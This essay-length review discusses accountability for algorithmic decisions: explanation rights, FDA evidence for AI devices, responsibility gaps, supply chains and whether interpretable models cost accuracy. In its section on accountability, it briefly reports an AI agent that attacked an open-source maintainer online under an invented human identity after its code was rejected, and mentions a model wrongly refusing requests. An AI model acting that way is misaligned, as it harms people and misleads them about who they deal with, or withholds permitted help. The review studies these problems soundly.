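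Zerilli and colleagues still support a right to an explanation, but they dispute what form it should take. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance", which means explaining behaviour by treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, we say that an official refused parole because she believed the prisoner was dangerous and wanted to protect the public. Zerilli and colleagues want explanations of algorithms to resemble this rather than describe the software's architecture.

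Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a stricter standard for algorithms in some situations. For example, they think that when a technical detail makes a system malfunction, its design should be explained. Suppose a software fault counts each of our claimant's house moves twice. "The system considered you high-risk because you move often" would sound like a good reason but hide the fault. To find it, an engineer would have to look at how the program counts addresses. Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention, without developing the point, that people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive kinds of transparency.

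Other philosophers have replied that giving reasons changes how people behave. An official who says that she refuses parole only to dangerous prisoners has some motive to stick to that in the next case. A program that explains a model's decisions after the fact does not adjust the model to match its explanations. A faulty model can also repeat its mistake in thousands of cases, more than a careless official would handle.

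These replies justify a stricter standard where a fault is likely or would spread widely, but they do not show that every system must be fully explainable. Zerilli and colleagues are right that comparing AI with an ideal official, who knows and honestly reports all her reasons, makes AI look worse than it should. But human opacity is a reason to check officials' decisions too, which is partly why tribunals exist.

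### What the regulator would need

People trust medicines without an explanation of how they work because somebody tests them and can take them off the market. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also authorises AI medical devices, so its record is evidence of whether licensing works as well for those devices as it does for medicines.

A 2024 review of the FDA's public summaries for 692 approved AI devices found that only 62, or 9.0 percent, contained a prospective post-market surveillance study, one that follows a device's performance after it goes on sale. Konrad and colleagues first report this figure correctly but later describe it as the share of devices with a surveillance plan. The figure doesn't show that, because a company may have a plan that the public summary leaves out. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found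 that many summaries lacked even the design of the study supporting the device.

Evidence from before release is also scarce. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials, and only three of those trials mainly measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. They relied on links in FDA summaries, so they may have missed some trials. The FDA also does some monitoring that it does not publish.

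The main reason for the shortage is that most AI devices do not go through anything like the process for a new drug. A drug company normally has to show in clinical trials that its product is safe and effective. The maker of an AI device can usually show instead that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which may have been authorised in the same way. Regulators could treat AI as they treat paracetamol, but the FDA mostly does not do so now. London's principle still holds, since he asked for prospective trials, but a hospital cannot cite it just because a device has FDA clearance.

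The harm done by the missing evidence is less clear. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, of which 43 had been recalled. The recall rate was 7.8 percent for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6 percent for those with one. The gap shrank when they adjusted for other differences. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9 percent without a study and 3.7 percent with one, with large uncertainty around both figures. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* found that AI devices had a lower recall rate than other devices authorised by the same route.

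Low recall rates are reassuring only if failures are noticed. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) examined the FDA's public database of adverse events and found that much of the information was missing, vague or inaccurate. The reports did not cover some of the most important risks, such as training data that did not represent the patients a model was used on. A doctor also may not realise that a model contributed to a missed tumour, and so would not report it.

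A regulator also needs enough independence to judge the evidence it receives. Industry sponsored 32 of the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, and most of the 34 measured diagnostic accuracy or some other substitute for patients' health. Companies pay for many drug trials too, so sponsorship alone does not discredit the results. But unless the regulator can order different tests, it depends on companies for both the data and the choice of what to measure. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that institutions can abuse the trust their argument relies on.

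The welfare score is in a weaker position than a medical device because nobody in our example licenses it. The agency saves money whenever it stops a payment, and claimants who give up without appealing leave no record of a mistake. A regulator would need the power to make the agency investigate a random sample of flagged and unflagged claimants and hand over the results. It would also need to be able to suspend the score if too many of the flagged claimants turned out to be honest. An auditor hired by the vendor could count the errors but could not make the agency stop using the score.

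## Why explanation fails when no one has to answer

A claimant who understood the fraud score perfectly would be in much the same position as that auditor. She could show that the agency had made a mistake, but she could not make anyone put it right. For this reason, some critics expect explanations to do little for the people whom automated systems harm. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person gets a remedy for a wrongful decision, such as restored benefits or compensation, only if she has an explanation of it, somebody identifies the responsible party, her case reaches a forum, and the forum acts.
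2. Explaining the system provides only the explanation.
3. So where the other conditions seldom hold, better explanations will lead to few extra remedies.

A case that fails any one of the conditions fails altogether. In *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) describe explainability without accountability as "description without judgement". They report that organisations routinely deploy these models without naming anyone accountable or giving people a defined way to get a correction.

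### A thousand wrongful decisions

Some invented figures show how the argument works. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 wrongful decisions in a year and properly explains 40 percent of them, or 400. Lawyers trace half of those, or 200, to a responsible party. Only 20 percent of the traced decisions, or 40, reach a forum, and the forum remedies half of them. That leaves 20 of the original 1,000 decisions with a remedy. The table shows how the result would change if some of these rates were higher.

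| Situation | Explained | Traced | Reach a forum | Forum acts | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At present | 40% | 50% | 20% | 50% | 20 |
| Perfect explanation | 100% | 50% | 20% | 50% | 50 |
| Full tracing and doubled access | 40% | 100% | 40% | 50% | 80 |
| Perfect explanation that also doubles access | 100% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 100 |

If the agency explained every decision, 950 people would still get nothing. Full tracing and doubled access would help more people than perfect explanation, even if the agency explained no more decisions than before.

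This comparison favours the critics because it sets one improvement against two. Full tracing or doubled access alone would produce only 40 remedies, fewer than perfect explanation would. The comparison also assumes that explanation has no effect on the later links. If people who understand a decision are more likely to appeal, perfect explanation would need to raise access only from 20 to 32 percent to produce the same 80 remedies. The dispute therefore depends on how much, if at all, explanation strengthens the other links.

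Nobody has good figures for a real chain. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that technical researchers measure things like bias and false statements, but governance researchers don't measure human oversight or redress. One lawsuit suggests that access can be very low. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) reports that the families who sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict alleged that the company knew the tool had a 90 percent error rate and counted on fewer than 1 percent of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the tool was only a guide and never determined coverage. If 1 percent of wrongful decisions reached a forum, at most 10 in 1,000 could be remedied, even if every other link in the chain worked perfectly.

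### Four barriers to finding who is responsible

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in societies that depend on computers. She updated them for machine learning in a 2022 article with Cooper and other colleagues.

Nissenbaum called the first barrier the problem of many hands. A company's software may be the work of several teams, none of which made all the decisions, and it may depend on other companies' programs and on hardware that can also fail. Machine learning adds more hands, since one group decides what the model should predict, another trains many versions and picks the best, and a third monitors how it performs in use. Developers also build on general-purpose models that other companies have trained. Suppose a small firm adapts one to screen job applications, and it turns out to be biased. The firm may have used the model for an unsuitable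 task, or the company that released it may have failed to say which tasks it was suited to. Knowing which words in an application lowered its score would not show who was at fault.

The second barrier is the habit of treating errors as "bugs", unfortunate but inevitable. Cooper and colleagues think this excuse is more plausible for machine learning, where some error is normal. In their example, developers expect a system that detects skin cancer to be right 94 percent of the time, and it is. If a hospital used it on 10,000 people, about 600 would get a wrong result, and the developers could tell each of them that such mistakes were bound to happen. Some mistakes were inevitable across the whole group, but somebody decided that 94 percent accuracy was good enough and chose what the hospital would do to catch the errors.

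People can also use the computer as a scapegoat. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet helps cause the death but intends nothing. Randomness is a newer scapegoat. Changing the order of the training examples can alter how well a model detects tumours, so a developer can blame a missed tumour on chance. Cooper and colleagues point out that a developer can switch between excuses. If a forum does not accept that a mistake fell within the expected error rate, the developer can call it a bug, and if the forum rejects that too, go back to the error rate.

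Nissenbaum's last barrier is ownership without liability, in which companies claim strong property rights in their software but use their terms of service to disclaim responsibility for what it does. Rudin's "conflict of responsibility" describes much the same incentive. Vendors cite trade secrecy to keep out independent auditors, and manufacturers may blame users for misusing the product, as Cooper and colleagues illustrate with accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

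A good explanation could help with some of these barriers, though it can't cancel a disclaimer in a contract. If an engineer can show that the cancer system fails on dark skin because the training images contained little of it, the developers can no longer call the failure bad luck. Something similar happened in research on algorithmic fairness. Computer scientists traced much of the discrimination to biased data and developed ways to reduce it, rather than dismissing it as an unavoidable bug, so people now expect developers to deal with it. Cooper and colleagues take this as evidence that the barriers can be weakened.

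### When nobody had control

When many people are involved, it is hard to find the one responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias thought that with machines that learn, there may be no responsible person at all. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), he started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. A manufacturer normally passes control to the user through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. Even a candle has an implicit manual. If the owner uses the candle properly and burns down his house, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

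A machine that changes its own behaviour in use does not fit this division. Matthias imagined a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The user did nothing wrong. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but it could not have predicted or prevented this delay. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

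Opacity is part of his argument. He contrasted neural networks with older expert systems, whose rules people could read and correct at any time. If developers can see what a system has learned, they have more control over it and less excuse when it does harm. An interpretable model might therefore narrow the gap, although a lift that learns by trial and error would still have to make some errors.

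The manufacturer did control whether to sell a lift that learns. Matthias accepted that it might be responsible for selling the lift if it had not warned buyers of the dangers, but he treated this as a separate question. For the fraud score, responsibility for the decision to use the system is the main question. The agency chose to stop payments based on a score, and it could have checked each case first, even if no one could have predicted this claimant's result. There seem to be too many responsible parties here. A forum can also require an account from someone who is not to blame, so the tribunal can question the agency even if no one is blameworthy.

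Matthias later put more weight on power. He said in The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

### The person nearest the machine

When nobody else answers for a failure, the blame may fall on whoever was closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. As *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) summarises her idea, a human operator with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation.

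Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, describe how this could happen in therapy. A company runs several chatbots that advise patients at the same time, and one human therapist takes over whenever a chatbot produces something on a list of warning signs. The therapist is responsible if a patient comes to harm, but has little influence over what the chatbots tell patients. Percy and d'Avila Garcez compare checking a stream of polished AI text for mistakes to looking for discoloured pixels in a photograph, which human attention is badly suited to.

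This is a problem for Baum and colleagues' proposal to explain recommendations so that the person who makes the final decision can be responsible for it. Herbert, their personnel manager, may learn from an explanation that the system marked April down because of her university, but he still needs time to investigate and the authority to overrule the system. If his employer expects him to get through 200 applications a day, the explanation may mainly serve as evidence against him, because the employer can point out that the information was on his screen. Baum and colleagues could answer that he is not fully responsible if he had no real choice. That seems right, but then his employer has to give him time and authority as well as an explanation if he is to be responsible.

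### Suppliers behind suppliers

Tracing responsibility is even harder when the parts of a system belong to different companies and run at the same time. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue that most work on algorithmic accountability looks at one organisation and its software, whereas many systems now depend on data passing between several organisations. Even a home thermostat may use forecasts from a national weather service, which relies on readings from thermometers that belong to others.

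One of their examples is exam-monitoring software that repackages Amazon's facial recognition service and is sold to universities. Suppose the software wrongly reports that a different person sat a student's exam. The university sees a warning from its vendor. The vendor sent the student's picture to Amazon and got a result back, but the model runs on Amazon's computers and Amazon can change it. Amazon knows how the model works but may have no idea that a university used the result to accuse someone of cheating. The student might learn from an explanation of the face match that poor lighting made her hard to recognise, but she would not learn who decided how close a match had to be, or who should have tested the service in student bedrooms.

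Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what each company can see along the chain its "accountability horizon". This horizon results partly from business decisions. Large providers use standard contracts, at least with smaller customers, and do little to check who their customers are or what they want the service for. Cobbe and colleagues argue that providers try to arrange supply chains so that they keep control and commercial advantage while limiting their legal risk. The same provider may also appear at several points in one chain, for example by selling a model to one company and server space to another.

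According to a review of the article on the legal scholarship website Jotwell, most proposed rules on algorithmic accountability assume that some organisation has the power to control the system. Cobbe and colleagues claim only that this organisation is much harder to find than legislators tend to suppose, not that it never exists. Researchers know rather little about how common these arrangements are. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that they have done relatively little to document the relationships between the companies involved.

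Language models have made the companies at the start of the chain more important. Percy and d'Avila Garcez write that when they first worked on accountability, in 2021, it was reasonable to concentrate on the team that built an application, because the underlying services were mostly things like storage and standard software. Many applications now depend on a model from one of a few large developers, who revise their models without announcing a schedule and only partly understand the new abilities and weaknesses. A company could test its benefits chatbot thoroughly in March and find in April that it gives different answers, although the company has changed nothing.

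Percy and d'Avila Garcez would make each layer of the chain accountable for its own contribution. The model's developer would supply documentation, test results and safety guarantees, application companies would rely on these in their contracts, and independent auditors would check them. Percy and d'Avila Garcez also want licences for suppliers and a system for reporting incidents. This could work well for a bank that can threaten to take its business elsewhere. A small charity that accepts the developer's standard contract would have trouble getting a useful guarantee, let alone enforcing one, so somebody else would probably have to impose one on the developer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. That seems fairer than blaming the last company in the chain, but a forum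 would need evidence from every company to divide responsibility this way.

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that reforms like these sometimes cannot succeed. They used 15 papers and interviews with 27 AI professionals to identify 20 conditions that can make accountability impossible. They found 17 of these conditions in OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents. In one incident, the maintainer of an open-source project rejected an OpenClaw agent's code submission, and the agent then attacked the maintainer online. The agent was using an invented human identity, and nobody could identify the person running it, so the only identifiable actor was software that could not be punished.

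In that case, explaining why the agent attacked the maintainer would not give anyone a person to complain about. When Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues say accountability is impossible, they mean under the current arrangement, which they accept can change. If websites admitted only agents with a registered operator, for instance, the maintainer would have someone to pursue.

### Can explanations shift the blame?

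Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) go further than critics who say that explanations achieve little. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, they argue that post-hoc explanations can make matters worse by shifting blame from developers to the software or the person it harmed.

Lima and colleagues base their argument about software on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of blame, in which we blame people in response to the reasons they acted on. A post-hoc explanation looks like a list of reasons, so software that displays "I rejected this application because of the missed payments" may seem to have acted for reasons, and to deserve blame if those reasons were bad. Lima and colleagues add that people tend to overrate systems that provide explanations, and that we blame those who seem capable of preventing a harm.

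In experiments, people have blamed AI systems for their decisions, and one study found that they blame a system that makes bail decisions about as much as they blame human judges. People did so whether or not the systems explained themselves, so the claim that explanations increase the blame is still a prediction. *The Conscience Fallacy* describes a similar danger with language models that developers train on a written set of principles. If such a model wrongly refuses a request, people may blame the model and overlook the company that chose the principles and the training data.

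The argument about the person affected seems stronger to me in its practical consequences than the argument about software.

Suppose the agency tells the welfare claimant that she would have kept her benefit if she had filed one more report on time. This counterfactual is true, but it makes the loss sound like her own doing. She did not choose to count late reports, give them 2 points each or set the threshold at 10. Supporters of counterfactuals say they give people more control, but Lima and colleagues reply that this control is often an illusion. An applicant who learns that she needed more collateral for a loan may have no way to get any.

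Developers and the organisations that use their systems can exploit this because they choose which explanation people see. The agency could equally have told the claimant that she would have kept her benefit if the threshold had been 11. Lima and colleagues borrow the term "agency laundering" for using an algorithm to distance oneself from a questionable decision, and they fear that explanations will make it easier.

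They consider the objection that courts can hold developers liable whomever the public blames. They reply that public opinion influences legislators, and that people may reject a technology if the law on it conflicts with their sense of who is at fault. This reply is rather speculative. A more direct problem is that a claimant who thinks the loss was her own fault is less likely to appeal. In the invented example, if perfect explanations persuaded so many people to give up that access fell from 20 to 8 percent, there would still be 20 remedies.

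Lima and colleagues still consider explainable systems necessary for using algorithms responsibly. They prefer interpretable models to post-hoc explanations because building one draws attention to the developers' choices. They also want the law to specify in advance what developers, users and affected people are each responsible for. They suggest that an explanation might have to state that the software has no intentions. This statement would be easy to add, but it would not help a claimant who blames herself.

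### Blame and compensation

A victim may be able to get compensation without settling who is to blame. *(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that deciding who is to blame for a harm and deciding who must compensate the victim require different information, and that an answer to one question does not entail an answer to the other.

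Before blaming the vendor's developers for the claimant's loss, a tribunal would have to find out what they knew about the score's errors and whether they could have prevented them. Opacity could make that impossible. It could have little effect on compensation, though, because the tribunal might need to know only that the agency stopped her benefit wrongly and that the law makes the agency pay for such mistakes.

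Under such a rule, the agency in the invented example would have to pay for every wrongful decision that reached the forum, whether or not anyone had explained it or traced the fault. Then 200 of the 1,000 cases would reach the forum. If the forum still remedied half, there would be 100 remedies, as many as in the best row of the table. So the first premise of the critics' argument is too strong, because some remedies do not require an explanation of the system.

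The claimant would still have to show that the decision was wrong, which is hard if the agency gives her nothing specific to disprove. Even if the agency compensated her, it could keep using the score and making the same mistake about other people, most of whom will not appeal.

### How opacity weakens the other links

Supporters of explanation can reply that the second premise is wrong too, because opacity weakens every link. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) expects opacity to remain one of the most serious obstacles for victims who must prove that a fault or defect caused their loss. On this view, a forum may fail to act because nobody can show it what went wrong. Buijsman likewise thinks that people need to know the reasons for a system's decisions to contest them effectively. But *Liability regimes in the age of AI* also warns that an explanation of a black box may not be enough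 to prove causation. A list of the inputs that raised the claimant's score does not prove that a defect in the vendor's model caused her to lose her benefit.

The critics' argument is most convincing against explanations of the model alone, which are what most technical methods produce. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) describes "unwitting opacity", which arises when organisations do not think to record how they designed and used a system. If nobody at the agency wrote down who set the threshold at 10 points, or why, analysing the model will not reveal this information. The paper proposes keeping suitable records at every stage, from the decision to commission a system to any later investigation. An explanation based on these records would identify the people responsible as well as describe the model.

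Some technical work does help with tracing. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, try to work out which stage of a model's training produced a particular behaviour. Developers often train a model on general data first, then on data for a particular task, and then adjust its behaviour further. For each stage, Zhang and colleagues ask how the finished model would have behaved if that stage had not happened but all the others had. If θ stands for the numbers that make up the actual model, θ′ for those of the model without stage S, and γ for how well a model handles a case x, then

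effect of S = γ(x, θ) − γ(x, θ′).

Suppose the model gives an honest claimant a 30 percent probability of being honest, but would have given her 70 percent without the second stage. The effect of the second stage is 30 − 70 = −40 percentage points, which is most of the model's error.

Retraining the model without each stage would take a lot of computation, so Zhang and colleagues estimate each stage's effect instead. They take the small change that each training step made to the model, estimate how later steps enlarged or reduced it, and add up these effects across the stage. They can reuse most of the calculation for new cases. In experiments with image classifiers and a toxic-text detector, the method identified stages at which models had picked up misleading correlations.

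This could be useful to a tribunal. If the vendor did the first stage of training and the agency did the second, using its own old case files, the tribunal would know to begin with the agency. Zhang and colleagues call their task "accountability attribution", but a training stage cannot answer questions or pay compensation, and one stage may involve several companies. Cooper and colleagues object to the phrase "accountable algorithms" for a similar reason, though they too regard tracing harm through the stages of development as a technical problem that researchers can solve. The method also relies on detailed records of the training run, which normally only the developer has, so a claimant could use it only if the tribunal had the power to make the developer hand over those records.

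## Does an interpretable model cost accuracy?

The tribunal would need training records less if the vendor had sold the agency a model that people could read. Rudin thinks such a model usually exists for decisions like this one. If it is as accurate as the black box, the agency needs some special reason to buy the black box. If it is much less accurate, a law that pushed organisations towards interpretable models would lead to financial losses or deaths. Suppose a hospital screens 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 have cancer. If a black box finds 90 percent of the cancers and an interpretable model finds 88 percent with the same number of false alarms, the interpretable model misses 20 more cancers.

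Rudin's rule forbids a black box only where an interpretable model does equally well, so it would not apply to that hospital. The rule's practical effect depends on how large the accuracy gaps usually are and how large a gap people would still accept as equal performance.

### Models that add up curves

Recent tests concentrate on additive models. An additive model has a separate curve for each input, reads a number of points off each curve, and adds them up:

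score = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

The lender's formula, 2 × income − 3 × debt, is the simplest kind, because its curves are straight lines. The debt curve could also bend at 3.5, as in the earlier example, taking off 3 points for each unit of debt up to 3.5 and 6 points for each unit above it. An applicant with income 5 and debt 4 would get 10 points for income and lose 13.5 for debt, for a score of −3.5. The lender could print the debt curve, and anyone could see where it bends and ask why.

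This basic kind of model cannot deduct extra points from people who have both a low income and a high debt, because that penalty depends on two inputs at once. Newer versions, such as the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), therefore add terms for pairs of inputs. According to InterpretML's documentation, *Explainable Boosting Machine*, users can sort the terms by how much each contributed to a particular prediction. A refused applicant could then see the largest contributions to her own prediction first. But 20 inputs form 190 pairs, and a model that used all of them would still be additive but not easy to read.

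### Tests on tables of data

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven additive models with seven commonly used models on 20 tables of data. They tried many settings for each model, which took 68,500 runs. Five of the commonly used models were black boxes, such as XGBoost, which adds up a long series of decision trees. The other two were a single decision tree and linear or logistic regression. Kruschel and colleagues concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data.

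That modest claim refutes the view that only black boxes can be accurate, but interpretable models could still be slightly less accurate on average, or much less accurate on some tabular datasets.

A comparison also depends on which interpretable model represents the group. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, counting a method twice if it could predict both quantities and yes-or-no outcomes. The EBM ranked first at predicting quantities, such as prices, and plain linear models ranked near the bottom. For yes-or-no outcomes, the EBM had a slight advantage, naive Bayes did badly, and the rest were hard to tell apart. A vendor could therefore exaggerate the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model if it compared its black box for predicting prices with linear regression.

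The study included no black boxes, so it cannot show whether interpretable models are less accurate than they are. It also did not measure how easily people understand different kinds of models. In its tests, an algorithm that searches for the smallest good decision tree took about 100 times as long as the standard method. Its trees were much smaller but no more accurate. The extra time would matter little to a court or welfare agency that trained such a model once a year.

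### The new black boxes

Black-box models for tabular data have improved a good deal since Rudin wrote. The newest are tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN, the best known. Developers train such a model on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. A user then gives it a new table in which some rows have known outcomes, and it predicts the outcomes for the others without further training. The welfare agency could feed in its old case files together with the claimant's. It would get a prediction, but there would be no fraud formula that a tribunal could order anyone to produce, only the old files and a large general-purpose network.

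TabArena, a public ranking that researchers keep up to date, includes both these models and the EBM. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, checked 1,053 datasets by hand and kept 51. They rate models with the Elo system, which comes from chess. Each dataset counts as a match between every two models, and a gap of 400 points means that the higher-rated model should win about ten times for each time it loses. In general,

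expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)).

Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* gives the ratings as of June 2026. The last column of the table applies the formula to them.

| Model | Type | Elo | Expected wins against the EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | Tabular foundation model | 1673 | 91% |
| LightGBM | Many decision trees added together | 1433 | 72% |
| EBM | Additive | 1272 | – |
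| Linear or logistic regression | Weighted sum | 962 | 14% |

Other models have since overtaken TabPFN-3. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) reports that its largest model, with 214 million parameters, now ranks first, ahead of LimiX-2.

These ratings seem to count against Rudin's view, and they may even overstate how well a readable EBM performs. The rated EBM is a weighted blend of several tuned versions, which can be harder to read than any one of them. *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* (mindfulmodeler, 2026) notes that people from the laboratory behind TabPFN are involved in TabArena. The newsletter finds no sign of impropriety, and rival developers' models have since taken first place, but independent evaluation would be better.

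### How a ranking can hide a tiny gap

Elo counts wins but ignores their margin. For yes-or-no tasks, which make up 30 of the 51 according to *Position* (2026), the winner is the model with the higher AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the outcome than to a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1.

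Suppose two fraudulent claimants score 9 and 5, and three honest ones score 7, 4 and 2. That makes six pairs of one fraudulent and one honest claimant. The fraudulent claimant scores higher in five of them, all except the pair with 5 and 7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Suppose one model has an AUROC of 0.801 on every dataset and another has 0.800. The first wins every match and ranks far ahead, although it puts only one more pair in a thousand in the right order. TabArena also publishes improvability, which evaluma's *Distance from the Best* describes as the average percentage by which a model would have to reduce its error to match the best model on each dataset. If error means the distance from a perfect AUROC, the second model would have to reduce its error by half a percent, from 0.200 to 0.199. Someone deciding whether to give up a readable model should look at this figure before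 the Elo rating.

In medicine, new black-box models and older methods often differ little in accuracy. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026) compared TabPFN with twelve older methods on twelve yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting survival or whether a cancer would spread, with 788 to 139,528 patients per task. TabPFN beat the best older method on two of the twelve tasks. Most differences in AUROC were within 0.02, or at most two correctly ranked pairs of patients in a hundred.

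The 16.7 percent figure understates how well TabPFN did. If all 13 methods were equally good, each would come first on about one task in 13, whereas TabPFN came first on two of twelve. A hospital also has to choose its method before it knows which will win. The results don't show that doctors can manage with interpretable models either, because the "established" methods include LightGBM, which is also a black box.

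There is less evidence about how much accuracy the simplest models lose. In tests by the consultancy AIMultiple, logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.912 on tables that contained only numbers, against 0.937 for LimiX-2. On tables that mixed numbers with other kinds of columns, logistic regression averaged only 0.775. A developer who insists on a plain weighted sum may therefore lose much more accuracy on some tables than on others.

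### Data from outside the training set

Most of these comparisons test a model on cases drawn at random from the same data as its training cases. Erickson and colleagues left other situations to future work. But organisations often use a model on people unlike those in the training data, for instance when an agency extends a fraud score to a new region.

In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested this with their own additive model. On 300 ordinary datasets, it ranked 11th of 29 models for predicting quantities and 7th of 32 for predicting categories. They then took datasets with numerical outcomes, used an algorithm to search each for a region that would be hard to predict from the rest, removed that region from the training data, and tested the models on it.

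Accuracy here is measured by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than always guessing the average. On 22 datasets, both the additive model and LightGBM got worse, but LightGBM's R² fell by 0.25 more on average. Two datasets account for much of that average, and the median difference was about 0.12. The additive model lost less accuracy on 18 of the 22. This may be because smooth curves continue sensibly into a gap in the data, where a model made of many small steps does not.

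This is encouraging for interpretable models, though Dimitriadis and colleagues were testing their own model and did not include a tabular foundation model in this part. Their model also uses every pair of inputs. They found that a version without pairs did less well, so including pairs made the model more accurate but harder to read.

### When a constraint must cost accuracy

In 2020 the computer scientists Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, Shai Ben-David and Daniel Roy approached the question mathematically. They did not try to define interpretability. They supposed that somebody had already marked certain models as interpretable, and asked what happens when a developer may choose only from those. Learning theory divides the error of the chosen model into two parts:

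error = lowest error possible within the permitted set + extra error from learning on limited data.

Restricting the set to interpretable models can never reduce the first part of the error, but it tends to reduce the second, because a developer with fewer models to choose from is less likely to pick one that fits chance patterns in the data. The restriction must reduce accuracy when the best interpretable model is worse than the best model overall and there is so much data that the second part almost disappears. If one of the interpretable models is as good as any other model, the restriction need not reduce accuracy.

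Suppose the best possible black box would misclassify 10 percent of cases and the best possible additive model 12 percent. With 500 records, limited data might add 5 percentage points to the black box's error and 1 point to the additive model's, so the additive model would be more accurate, with an error of 13 percent against 15. With 500,000 records, the extra error might be 0.1 points for both, and the black box would be more accurate, with an error of 10.1 percent against 12.1.

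Past results fit this pattern reasonably well. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither type of model consistently performed better, though neural networks tended to do better when there were more records and more inputs. But the median network had only 21 parameters, according to the insurance-pricing blog Burning Cost (2026), so the review provides little evidence about current networks.

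Tabular foundation models weaken the advantage that simple models have on small tables. They have already learned from a vast number of other tables, so they do not have to learn everything from the agency's 500 records. Erickson and colleagues found that these models did especially well on small datasets.

### Images and text

Rudin accepts that her argument from noisy outcomes does not extend to images or text. What a photograph shows does not depend on chance, so a more complex model can find real patterns, such as the shape of an ear, that a simple one cannot.

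Additive models are also poorly suited to images and text, because what a pixel or word means depends on the others around it. An additive model of a photograph would award points for the brightness of each pixel separately, but a dark pixel may belong to a cat or to a sofa, and moving the cat slightly changes most of the pixels. In text, the word "not" counts in a claimant's favour in "she did not hide her income" and against her in "she did not report her income", so no fixed number of points suits both sentences. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models perform worse on data dominated by interactions among many inputs, and images and text are extreme cases of such data.

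Noise depends on the outcome being predicted, though, not on the format of the input. Predicting from a scan whether a patient will die within a year is a noisy problem, even though the scan is an image. A simple model might predict this well if somebody first reduced the scan to a few meaningful measurements, such as the width of a tumour. A neural network might have to do the measuring, and that step would remain opaque, but a radiologist could check the width.

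### Deciding for a particular task

For bail, credit and similar decisions based on a modest number of meaningful facts, a good interpretable model is probably only slightly less accurate than a black box, and sometimes just as accurate. It is reasonable to ask the seller of a black box to show what the buyer would gain. For most work with images and language, an interpretable model is likely to be much less accurate, and strictly requiring one would amount to banning the most capable systems. The loss of accuracy is contested for large tables with many interacting inputs, such as card payment records, where a black box may find combinations that no short list of curves can represent.

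An organisation could settle such a case by testing both kinds of model on its own recent cases that neither model saw in training. It should count mistakes at the threshold it will use, since AUROC averages over all thresholds. Suppose the welfare agency investigates 2,000 randomly chosen claims. The two models disagree on 100 of them, and the black box is right on 60 and the additive model on 40, so the black box's error rate is one percentage point lower. If the models were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 6 percent of the time, so 2,000 claims are barely enough to detect a difference of one point. To detect a difference of a fifth of a point, the agency would need about 50,000 claims.

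The agency would then have to decide whether one point is worth more than a score that claimants can check. It should also watch who prepares the models, since a vendor has little reason to tune the additive model well. Burning Cost reports that across the 143 papers, between 76 and 97 percent of the variation in relative performance came from which research team ran the comparison.

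## Do explanations describe what the model does?

An organisation that keeps a black-box model because it is a percentage point more accurate has to explain the model's decisions afterwards. The explanation can be correct by its own definition and still mislead the person who receives it.

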